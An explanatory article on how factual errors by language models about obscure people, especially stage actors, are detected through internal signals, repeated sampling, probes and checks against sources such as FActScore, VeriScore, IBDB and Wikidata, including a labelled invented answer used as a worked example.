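Differences in accuracy between actors can make a list less likely to be entirely right, even if the average accuracy stays the same. Suppose an answer makes three claims about each of five actors, and the errors are independent. If every claim has a 90% chance of being right, the whole answer has about a 21% chance. If claims about four famous actors are each 97.5% accurate and claims about one obscure actor are 60% accurate, the average is still 90%, but the chance that the whole answer is right falls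 to about 16%.

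## Can errors be spotted without a reference source?

Looking up every claim in an answer takes time, and some facts about little-known people, such as a minor actor's debut, may be hard to find. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of error in the model itself, either by reading its internal activity or by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. These methods can show that a claim is doubtful, but they can't confirm that it is true.

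### How a familiar name leads to a false answer

Some models have internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such signals in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

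At each layer, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break this state down into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for components that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. The components that best separated the two were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of subject. One was active on LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another on an invented player called Wilson Brown and "20 Angry Men".

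The researchers then changed the strength of these components while the instruction-tuned model answered 100 questions about unknown subjects. With the "unknown" component strengthened, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer almost every time. It even declined a question about a famous basketball player. With this component blocked, it declined much less often. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

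The "unknown" component also reduced later layers' attention to the subject's name, which is needed to select the right fact. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the components they revealed controlled refusals in the instruction-tuned model. Instruction tuning therefore seems to connect an existing signal to refusal.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of components pushes the model towards replying that it lacks the information to answer. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, activates "known entity" components, which suppress this default. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin does not activate them, so the model declines to answer when asked which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer"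 components, the model quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any intervention. If a model recognises a name but can't recall the relevant fact, recognising the name may still suppress the refusal and lead the model to give a plausible answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" components were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. A question about the awards of an actor whose name appears in many cast lists could produce the same kind of error.

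These experiments show more clearly what the components can do than how much they matter in normal use. Ferrando and colleagues made changes about twice the size of the model's whole internal state at the layers concerned. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

### Recognising an athlete and inventing a title

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the gap between recognising a name and getting the facts right. It tested four versions of Bielik, a Polish model, ranging from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The questions asked who someone was, using the names of 42 famous Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Each model answered every question five times.

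In all four models, a classifier that read internal activity before the model answered separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of at least 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The smallest model did not describe any of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five answers, and the largest did so for only 19. Some of these failures occurred because a length limit cut answers short. Not counting omissions and cut-off answers as errors raised the totals to 6 and 33. The small models mostly failed by identifying the athlete correctly but adding invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. In 2,520 answers about all three groups, the models declined to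 answer twice and expressed doubt once.

### Asking the same question several times

Chatbot users normally can't see the model's internal activity, but they can repeat a question. If the model has a reliable record of the year of someone's debut, it should give the same year each time, whereas a guessed year may change. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a score based on this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

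1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1994" and "She made her debut in 1994" form one group. Another language model can make this judgement.
3. Measure how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

The score is the semantic entropy:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

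Here P(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum covers all the groups. The full method calculates P(c) from the probabilities the model assigned to the sampled answers. Many chatbots do not provide these probabilities, so a simpler version uses the share of answers in each group.

Suppose a model gives an actor's debut year ten times. It answers 1994 six times, 1995 twice, and 1992 and 1996 once each. The simpler version gives

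SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.09

| Ten sampled debut years | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| Nine the same, one different | 0.33 |
| Five of one year, five of another | 0.69 |
| Six, two, one and one, as above | 1.09 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |

A developer can set a threshold score above which the system declines to answer, warns the user or searches the web. The three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would score 1.10, the maximum for three answers.

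The grouping step can cause false alarms. A strict comparison groups two answers only if each implies the other, so it separates "1994" from "5 March 1994" because the year does not imply the full date. If six answers give the year and four give the full date, the entropy is 0.67, although all ten may be correct. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the comparison separated answers that dated the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service to 1998 from those that dated it to 1 October 1998.

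### Tests on biographies

SelfCheckGPT, another method based on repeated sampling, checks whether several sampled texts are consistent. It appeared in 2023, the same year as the first version of semantic entropy, and its developers tested it on biographies written by GPT-3.

Farquhar and colleagues first tested semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, on short answers to questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. A version that treated every different wording as a different answer scored 0.69. Another method, which uses the probability the model gives to its own answer being true, scored 0.70. The tests used open models from 2023 with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

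The researchers couldn't simply sample each biography again and compare the versions sentence by sentence, because one might start with the person's family and another with her career. So they split each biography into separate claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. For the claim that an actor made her debut in 1994, the question might be "When did she make her debut?" The original model answered each question three more times, without having to follow the wording of its biography. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the three new answers and the original claim, and averaged the results over all the questions about that claim.

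One test of semantic entropy used GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other biographical coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Semantic entropy separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. This result is encouraging for questions about little-known people, though 45 false claims are too few to measure the advantage precisely.

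Brzezinka's results also suggest that disagreement between a model's answers is a useful sign of error on questions about obscure people. With five answers per question, the largest Bielik model had an average entropy of 0.26 for famous athletes and 1.29 for obscure ones. Across all 126 names, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. Some of those names belonged to people who do not exist, and the models could hardly be right about them, so this was an easier task than finding errors in answers about famous athletes alone.

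The main practical drawback is the extra computation. Even with only one question per claim, checking a 15-claim answer this way takes 45 extra answers, plus the work of splitting the text, writing the questions and grouping the replies.

### Finding the doubtful name in a sentence

The probabilities that a model assigns to its own words can also provide evidence of errors, and they take less computation to obtain because the model calculates them while writing the original answer. They can also help identify which name or date may be wrong. But a low probability does not always indicate an error. After "Her stage credits include", a model might divide its probability evenly among five plays in which the actor really appeared. Each title would get only 20%, so a score based on that probability alone could flag a correct title as doubtful.

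*HalluEntity* (2025) tests such scores on biographies written by ChatGPT, using a dataset of 18,785 labeled entities, such as names and short phrases. It compares the labels with uncertainty scores calculated with 17 language models. Scores that took the surrounding text into account did better overall than those that treated each word separately.

More elaborate detectors still make many mistakes on this dataset. *Enoki* (2026) presents a detector that extracts individual facts from an answer and verifies each one. It reports an AUROC of 0.80 for the detector's best version and 0.78 for GPT-5.2 when simply prompted to find hallucinations. The difference was larger (0.55 against 0.37) on a measure that depends more on how many of the flagged items are really wrong.

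### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, like the one that separated famous athletes from invented ones. To detect errors, researchers train a probe on answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Once trained, it needs no reference source and adds little computation.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applies probes to long answers. The researchers labelled entities in the answers as supported or hallucinated, and their probe scores every token. In examples from medicine and mathematics, they highlight higher-scoring tokens more strongly. The same display could mark one false credit in an actor's biography without marking the rest of the sentence.

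Predicting errors is harder than recognising names. Ferrando and colleagues found a component in an instruction-tuned Gemma model whose activity before an answer predicted whether the answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. It also responded to passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Brzezinka's probes were inconsistent at separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes. The best reached 0.93, but its training data included only nine athletes with wrong answers.

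The average probability of the words in an answer is a simpler measure than a probe and may work better. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Detection Without Correction*, using 500 trivia questions and seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Word probability was the better predictor in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For the largest Pythia model, the AUROC was 0.76 for word probability and 0.66 for the probe, although the paper's text gives a wider gap than its table.

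An advantage of probes is that they can flag a likely error before the model writes anything. A chatbot could then search for a debut instead of stating a false one and later withdrawing it. But the early warnings in this study were weak, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.66 in the four largest models.

Roy and colleagues also tried to use the probes to correct errors. They shifted each model's internal state, at six strengths, along the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. No wrong answer became correct in any of the seven models. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect something that accompanies errors without causing them, or that changing one layer at one point was too crude.

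This result is compatible with the successful interventions on familiar names. Ferrando and colleagues changed whether a model answered, which requires no new information. Roy and colleagues counted only correct answers as successes, not refusals, and six of their seven models had no instruction tuning to teach them to decline. Making a model's internal state look more like that of a correct answer can't supply the title and year of an actor's debut if the model never stored them.

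### Errors that repeat every time

Repeated sampling fails when a model gives the same wrong answer each time, because the entropy of its answers is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not suited to consistent errors, such as those learned from mistakes in the training text. If many websites copied the wrong debut year for an actor, a model could repeat it as consistently as the correct one.

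Repeated sampling can also miss false claims about awards, because questions about them often have few possible answers. Suppose a model wrongly answers "yes" 95% of the time when asked whether an actress won a Tony. Ten independent samples would all be "yes" about 60% of the time, and the false win would then look completely certain.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make consistent errors, in which the main answer and 15 further samples are all wrong and all mean the same thing. Across nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. The number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. The questions covered trivia and science, and the share could be different for little-known performers,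 because a model's guesses may vary more when it lacks the facts.

Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors separately on the two kinds of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of questions.

| Detection method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
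| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fell to chance or below on repeated errors, largely because the researchers selected errors with no disagreement between samples, while some correct answers do show disagreement. But the probes also did worse, even though they do not compare samples. The table shows their scores on the same kind of questions they were trained on. When the researchers trained a probe on trivia and tested it on science, or the reverse, its AUROC on repeated errors was between 0.69 and 0.79.

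A second model helps because different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer through a second model and trained another probe on that model's internal activity. Someone without access to either model's internals could still ask two different chatbots the same question. If they disagree about an actor's debut, at least one is wrong or they define "debut" differently. If they agree, both may have learned the same mistake, and only a reference source can confirm whether the answer is right.

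## How is an answer checked against reference sources?

To confirm that an actor won a Tony, a checker has to find a record of the award and compare it with the claim. Human fact-checkers and automated systems follow much the same steps.

1. Identify the person, so that the evidence doesn't come from a namesake's career.
2. Split the answer into atomic facts.
3. Look for evidence on each fact, on a fixed page, in a database or through a web search.
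4. Label each fact, for example as supported or not supported.
5. Compute a score from the labels.

Many automated checkers build on FActScore, the measure that Min and colleagues introduced with their 2023 study of biographies. For a single answer y, the score is

f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ 1[C supports a]

A is the list of atomic facts in the answer y, |A| is their number, and C is the reference source. The bracket equals 1 if C supports the fact a and 0 if it does not, so f(y) is the fraction of the answer's facts that C supports, or its factual precision. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers.

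ChatGPT's sentences in the 2023 study contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

The formula rests on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. With equal weighting, falsely claiming that someone won a Tony lowers the score no more than giving the wrong birthplace. The average also leaves out abstentions, so a model could raise its score by declining every question about an obscure person. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts per answer next to the score.

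### The 2023 biographies

Min and colleagues chose 183 people who had both a Wikidata entry and an English Wikipedia page. They sorted candidates into four world regions and five levels of rarity, then sampled evenly from the 20 combinations. Rarity depended on the number of times Wikipedia mentioned a person or the number of views their page received, whichever was higher. People with a value below 100 were classed as "very rare", and those with 100,000 or more as "very frequent".

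The researchers asked three systems for a biography of each person. InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, and ChatGPT answered from memory, while PerplexityAI searched the web. InstructGPT drafted the list of atomic facts, which human annotators corrected. A separate group of freelance fact-checkers, who had passed a two-hour test, compared the facts with English Wikipedia. For a tenth of the data, two people labelled the facts independently and agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the system.

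The fact-checkers labeled each statement "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant". They used "irrelevant" for off-topic statements and for those that depended on an unsupported statement. For example, after rejecting the claim that Ylona Garcia appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, they marked the true statement that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show as irrelevant to her biography.

| System | FActScore | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Abstained | Atomic facts per biography |
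|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 26.3 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 34.7 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 40.8 |

The denominator includes irrelevant facts. ChatGPT's score of 58.3% is its 50.0% of supported facts divided by the 85.8% that remain after abstentions. Without the irrelevant facts, the three scores would be roughly 49%, 65% and 85%. PerplexityAI's score would rise the most because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

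ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least-known. PerplexityAI's score also fell by half, even though it uses search. In all three systems, facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than facts near the beginning. PerplexityAI's citations did not indicate whether a sentence was supported, since 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported sentences had citations.

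These figures are historical, since they describe systems from 2022 and 2023. The even sampling also probably gave very obscure people more weight than they have in ordinary use.

### Replacing the human checkers

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. InstructGPT splits the answer into facts, a search program finds five passages on the person's Wikipedia page, and a language model uses them to label each fact true or false.

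The passages are essential for an accurate check. When ChatGPT judged the facts in its own biographies, it rated 90.1% as true without the passages and 65.1% with them, while human checkers rated 58.3% as true. The closest estimate, 58.7%, came from combining a small Llama model with a second test, which hides each word of a fact in turn and measures how well it can be predicted from the passages. A fact counted as true only if it passed both. The second test rejected a claim that the architect Samuel Oboh, whom Wikipedia describes as Canadian, is Nigerian. The language model had accepted the claim, apparently because of his name.

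Min and colleagues used the automatic version to score 6,500 biographies. Scoring them by hand would have cost $26,000. The automatic version still depended on commercial models, which the companies can change or withdraw. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaced these with models that anyone can download, using Olmo to split the answer into facts and Gemma to check them. Lage and Ostermann compared its scores with those from the two original checkers on the same biographies, which ten models had written.

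| Writer of the biographies | Original checker with ChatGPT | Original checker with Llama | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1% | 59.9% | 50.1% |
| ChatGPT | 71.6% | 60.4% | 46.5% |
| InstructGPT | 52.8% | 41.7% | 35.9% |

OpenFActScore ranked the ten models in the same order as the ChatGPT-based checker, and its scores correlated above 0.99 with those of both original checkers. But GPT-4's score for the same biographies varied by 23 percentage points between checkers. An automatic FActScore is therefore useful for comparing models scored by the same checker, but much less useful as an absolute figure.

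### Searching beyond one page

FActScore looks for evidence on a page chosen in advance, so pronouns in the facts it checks don't cause problems. For example, it extracted the fact "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. "His" is clear enough when the fact is checked against Flaherty's own Wikipedia page, but as a web query the sentence could refer to anyone in the film.

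Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024. It uses Google Search instead of a fixed page. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) write in *VERISCORE* that SAFE adds two steps to FActScore's method of splitting text. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, and it discards facts that are not relevant to the question. Web search can find a regional newspaper's review of an actor who has no Wikipedia page. However, Bang and colleagues point out that search results change, which makes it hard to compare scores from different dates.

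Song and colleagues objected that SAFE extracted opinions and trivial statements as facts and sometimes counted the same information several times. For example, it split one sentence about Longwood House into separate facts that the house is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. The relevance step also discarded some relevant facts.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Each describes one event or state, with the time, place or other details needed to identify it. The model that extracts the claims receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace "she" with a name while extracting the claim. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

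VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and compares it with up to ten results. Song and colleagues had people do the same for 320 claims. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. The rest were inconclusive, mostly because the results didn't mention some part of the claim. VeriScore therefore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". For a little-known actor, that label will often mean that the search found too little, which is weaker evidence of an error than a source that gives a different date or title.

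The method is also slow. On one graphics processor, extracting claims from 400 answers took about four hours. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds on VeriScore and is meant to make the check faster.

### Giving credit for coverage

Precision alone favours short answers. A biography with two correct facts scores 100%, even if the reader learns almost nothing from it. SAFE and VeriScore therefore use F1@K, which combines precision with a form of recall:

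P = S/|A|

R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

S is the number of supported facts, and K is the number needed for full recall. If S is zero, the score is zero. When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(|A| + K). With K = 10, the two-fact biography scores 4/12, or 0.33.

Any K supported facts give full recall here, whereas recall for a list measures how many of the correct names appear. An actor's biography could reach K with schools, a birthplace and minor credits while leaving out the actor's only Tony award.

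Scores also depend heavily on K. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178 on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics that accompanied SAFE. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers from all the models they tested, which was 26 for biographies, so adding a few models that make many claims could raise K and lower the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the checker, instead describes K as the median number of supported claims. Results from two studies are comparable only if both use the same K.

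### When the evidence conflicts

Reference sources can disagree, as when one web page dates an actor's debut to 1994 and another to 1995. FActScore assumes that such conflicts do not arise, while VeriScore labels the disputed claim unsupported. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) calculates a probability that the claim is true.

Their method, FactReasoner, gives each fact a starting probability of 50% and each retrieved passage a 99% probability of being true. A language model then estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts the fact. In their example, one passage supports a fact with strength 0.8 and another contradicts it with strength 0.9. If both passages were certainly true, the calculation would be

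P(true) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.31

Allowing for the 1% chance that each passage is wrong raises this to 0.32, so the fact is probably false. But if a third passage contradicts the second one, the probability rises to 0.59. FactReasoner counts a fact as supported when it is more likely to be true than false. Similarly, a third page that disputed the 1995 debut date could make 1994 the more likely year.

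Marinescu and colleagues tested the method on 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already labelled. With Llama 3.1 70B as the underlying model, its estimates of a biography's factual precision were off by 11 percentage points on average. With the same model and passages, the average error was 16 points using FActScore's instructions and 27 points using VeriScore's.

Most of FactReasoner's improvement came from comparing each fact with every passage retrieved for the whole answer, rather than from its treatment of conflicts. A page found while checking a person's debut can therefore also confirm an award. When FactReasoner used only the passages retrieved for the fact in question, the average error was 23 points. Adding the relationships between passages made almost no difference, because most related passages agreed. For 31 facts with three passages each, the wider comparison can take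 almost 2,900 comparisons, whereas the older methods need one judgement per fact.

### OpenAI's two-step check

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a checker that does its own web browsing. OpenAI used it to check answers to prompts from LongFact and the FActScore biographies.

First, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 lists the factual claims in the answer that are relevant to the question, writing each as a sentence that makes sense alone. If the answer repeats a claim, o3 lists it once. OpenAI then divides the list into groups of ten and gives each group, along with the original question and answer, to a separate run of o3, which can make up to three web searches per claim. The run marks each claim true, false or unsure and records the links and extracts it used to decide.

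Giving the checker the original answer guards against mistakes in the first step. If o3 turned "made her debut in the 1994 season" into "made her debut in 1994", a source dating her first performance to late 1993 might contradict only the rewritten claim. OpenAI instructs the checker not to count that as an error. It also tells the checker to ignore statements about what is available online when the tested model had no web access. So if a model answering from memory writes that it finds no reliable information about an actor, the checker does not count that as an error.

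OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong, so a lower score is better, unlike with FActScore. OpenAI does not explain how claims marked unsure affect that share. This could matter a good deal for obscure performers, because three searches may leave many claims about them unresolved.

### Looking up a credit or an award

All these checkers mainly read free text, such as articles and search extracts. Free text can support almost any kind of claim, but the checker has to work out which person, production and year a sentence refers to. A structured record keeps these details in separate fields, so it is easier to compare with a claim, but it covers far fewer kinds of fact. For example, an awards database can confirm a prize but not where an actor trained.

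| Field | Where to look | Mistake to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Person | IBDB or Wikidata entry | A performer with the same name |
| Production | IBDB production entry | An off-Broadway run or another revival of the same show |
| Role | IBDB cast lists | A replacement credited with originating the part |
| Category | Tony Awards' records | Leading instead of featured, or musical instead of play |
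| Year | IBDB for debuts, Tony Awards' records for prizes | The opening year given as the award year |
| Won or nominated | Tony Awards' records | A nomination reported as a win |

To check a debut, one would find the earliest acting credit in the performer's IBDB entry. The entry for that production gives the dates of the first preview and the opening, and lists the cast.

Checking an award usually requires every field in the table except the role, plus the name of the prize. Playbill lists Martha Plimpton as a Tony nominee in 2007, 2008 and 2009, and as the winner of a Drama Desk Award and an Outer Critics Circle Award for featured actress in a play in 2007. It is therefore true that she won a featured-actress award in 2007, but false that she won a featured-actress Tony that year. Playbill also lists Anika Noni Rose as the winner of the Tony for featured actress in a musical in 2004 and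 a nominee for featured actress in a play in 2014. An answer that said she won in 2014 would have the right person and a real nomination but the wrong result.

Sources can use different names for the same award category. One Tony Award's full name is "Best Performance by an Actress in a Featured Role in a Play", which Playbill shortens to "Best Featured Actress in a Play". Inventaire, a website that uses Wikidata, gives an older name that includes the words "Supporting or Featured (Dramatic)". A program that compares only the wording could treat these as three prizes.

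Wikidata avoids this problem by giving the prize an identifier, Q627778. The property P166, "award received", links a winner's entry to it. The link can also include the year and the work. A checker needs both, because a query for P166 and Q627778 alone finds people who have ever won the prize and would not reveal a wrong year or production. Wikidata uses a separate property for nominations.

A missing entry means different things in different records. The Tony Awards publish the full list of nominees for each category and year, so a person who is not on the list was not nominated. Volunteers maintain Wikidata, so an award missing from a performer's entry may only mean that nobody has added it.

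### A worked example

Kara Young's Tony Awards show how the labels and scores work. The following answer is not from a language model. It is an invented reply, with deliberate errors, to a question about which Tonys she has won and who else was in contention:

> Kara Young won the 2024 Tony Award for Best Featured Actress in a Play, for *Purlie Victorious*. The other nominees included Juliana Canfield, for *Stereophonic*, and Celia Keenan-Bolger, for *Doubt*. Young won the same award in 2025, for *English*, and shared it with Jessica Hecht. The Tonys take their name from Antoinette Perry.

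The main reference source is the Tony Awards' list of winners and nominees in this category. IBDB's page of 2024 winners confirms Young's name and category but does not list the production beside them.

| Atomic fact | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Young won a Tony in 2024 | Supported | Listed as a winner |
| The 2024 award was for featured actress in a play | Supported | Same category |
| She won it for *Purlie Victorious* | Supported | Same production |
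| Canfield was a nominee in that category in 2024 | Supported | Listed as a nominee |
| Canfield's nomination was for *Stereophonic* | Supported | Same production |
| Keenan-Bolger was a nominee in that category in 2024 | Supported | Listed as a nominee |
| Keenan-Bolger's nomination was for *Doubt* | Not supported | It was for *Mother Play* |
| Young won a Tony in 2025 | Supported | Listed as the winner |
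| The 2025 award was for featured actress in a play | Supported | Same category |
| She won it for *English* | Not supported | She won for *Purpose* |
| She shared it with Hecht | Not supported | Hecht was only a nominee |
| The Tonys take their name from Antoinette Perry | Irrelevant | True, but not about Young or the nominees |

The errors are easy to miss because every part of them appears in the right record. Another actress received a nomination for *Doubt* in 2024, and Marjan Neshat received one for *English* in 2025. A checker that only looked for the names and titles on the page would accept both claims, so it also has to confirm that the person and the production belong to the same entry.

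The date of the record also matters. One version of the Tony Awards' *The Tony Award Nominations*, whose news items describe the 2025 ceremony as upcoming, lists Young for *Purpose* but doesn't mark a winner. Someone who checked the answer against that version could confirm her nomination but not her win.

Eight of the 12 facts are supported, so the answer's factual precision under FActScore's rule is 8/12, or 67%. Dropping the irrelevant fact raises it to 8/11, or 73%. OpenAI's checker would probably keep that fact as relevant, since the question is about the Tonys, and mark it true. If its labels for the other 11 facts matched the table, the error rate would be 3/12, or 25%.

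For F1@K with K = 10, precision is 8/12 and recall is 8/10:

F1@10 = 2 × 0.667 × 0.8 / (0.667 + 0.8) ≈ 0.73

This score equals 8/11 only by coincidence. With VeriScore's K of 26 for biographies, recall would be 8/26 and the score would drop to 0.42, although an answer about one performer's Tonys hardly needs 26 facts.

How the checker splits the text can also change the result. Following VeriScore's definition of a claim, the checker might keep each award or nomination as a single claim, with its category, year and production. The answer would then contain six claims: Young's two wins, the two other nominations, the shared prize and the origin of the name. The sources support Young's 2024 win, Canfield's nomination and the origin of the name, but the other three claims each contain an error. Precision would be 50%, because a wrong production now makes the whole claim about an award unsupported.

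## How reliable are the references and the automatic checkers?

Most facts about little-known performers are not recorded as completely as Tony Award nominations. If an actor's only Broadway job was as a replacement decades ago, Wikipedia may not mention it. A checker that relies on Wikipedia would then label a true claim about that job "not supported", the same label it gives to an invented credit.

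*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* measured how much the choice of reference matters. The researchers collected biographies from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and from versions of it trained to be more accurate. They checked the claims against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web results supported, while nearly every claim supported by Wikipedia was also supported on the web. The original model's factual precision was 35.1% with web search and 14.0% with Wikipedia. The checker read only extracts from each article, so it may have missed some of the support in Wikipedia.

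### How the records are compiled

The Broadway League, which runs IBDB, began organising its data for the site in 1996. According to IBDB's *About* page, most of the information comes from theatre programmes, usually from opening night. The rest comes from press reports, books, interviews and the League's archives. An opening-night programme can't list performers who joined the cast later, so their credits need other evidence.

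The database also has gaps. IBDB's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that staff are working backwards through history and that a note marks the shows they have not fully entered. An actor's absence from the listing of a show with that note is only weak evidence that the actor wasn't in it. Anyone can request a correction, but they have to prove it, usually by sending IBDB a copy of the relevant programme pages.

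The earliest entry on a performer's IBDB page is not always a Broadway debut, because the site's policies allow some one-off benefit concerts in Broadway theatres. The policies exclude touring productions, but the site's FAQ describes touring data as a recent addition.

IMDb depends more on its users, who can add titles and people, correct existing entries, and split or merge names. In the forum thread *Content verification*, an IMDb employee says that the company also gathers and verifies information with studios and filmmakers, and that it checks contributions for consistency. Such checks might catch a credit dated before the actor was born, but a plausible false credit could pass them.

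Volunteers write Wikipedia and Wikidata. Almost anyone can edit an entry directly, which allows quick corrections but also makes mistakes easy to add. Wikipedia's rules require a published source for any statement that readers are likely to challenge. They also discourage articles about people with little independent coverage, which excludes many minor stage actors. Wikidata covers more people, but its editors can add a statement without giving a source.

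### Two people with the same name

A checker can also go wrong by combining the records of two people. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, show a biography of "Dick Hanley" written by a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. It gives the birth year of a swimmer by that name (1936) and the death year of another Dick Hanley, known for American football (1970). The biography's FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact in it, even though the facts together don't match any one person.

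Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). For each name, they gave language models five Wikipedia passages and asked for a biography based on those passages. The passages kept their titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", which could help the models tell the people apart.

They then changed FActScore so that it no longer checks each fact in isolation. Their version, D-FActScore, has four steps.

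1. Split the answer into atomic facts.
2. Group the facts that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. Find the person in the reference source who best matches each group.
4. Check every fact in the group against that person's page only.

The score is

D-FActScore(y) = (1/|A|) Σᵢ Σ 1[Cᵢ supports a]

Here A is the list of all facts in the answer y, and Cᵢ is the page of the person matched to group i. The inner sum covers the facts a in that group.

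Suppose a biography of an actress contains ten facts, six true only of her and four true only of a singer with the same name. FActScore gives 10/10, because each fact is true of someone. If the text reads as the life of one woman, D-FActScore checks all ten facts against the actress's page and gives 6/10. If the text makes clear that it describes two women, D-FActScore separates the facts into two groups and gives 10/10.

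Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would identify | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. It often copied sentences from the passages, which kept the individual facts accurate, but it was worse at distinguishing between the people. ChatGPT usually made clear that it was describing more than one person.

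Chiang and Lee also built an automatic version, in which GPT-3.5 groups the facts. It ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did but gave higher scores, including one 8 points higher for Llama. The automatic version relies on Wikipedia having a separate page for each person. On the open web, a checker would first have to identify which reviews and cast lists belong to which actor.

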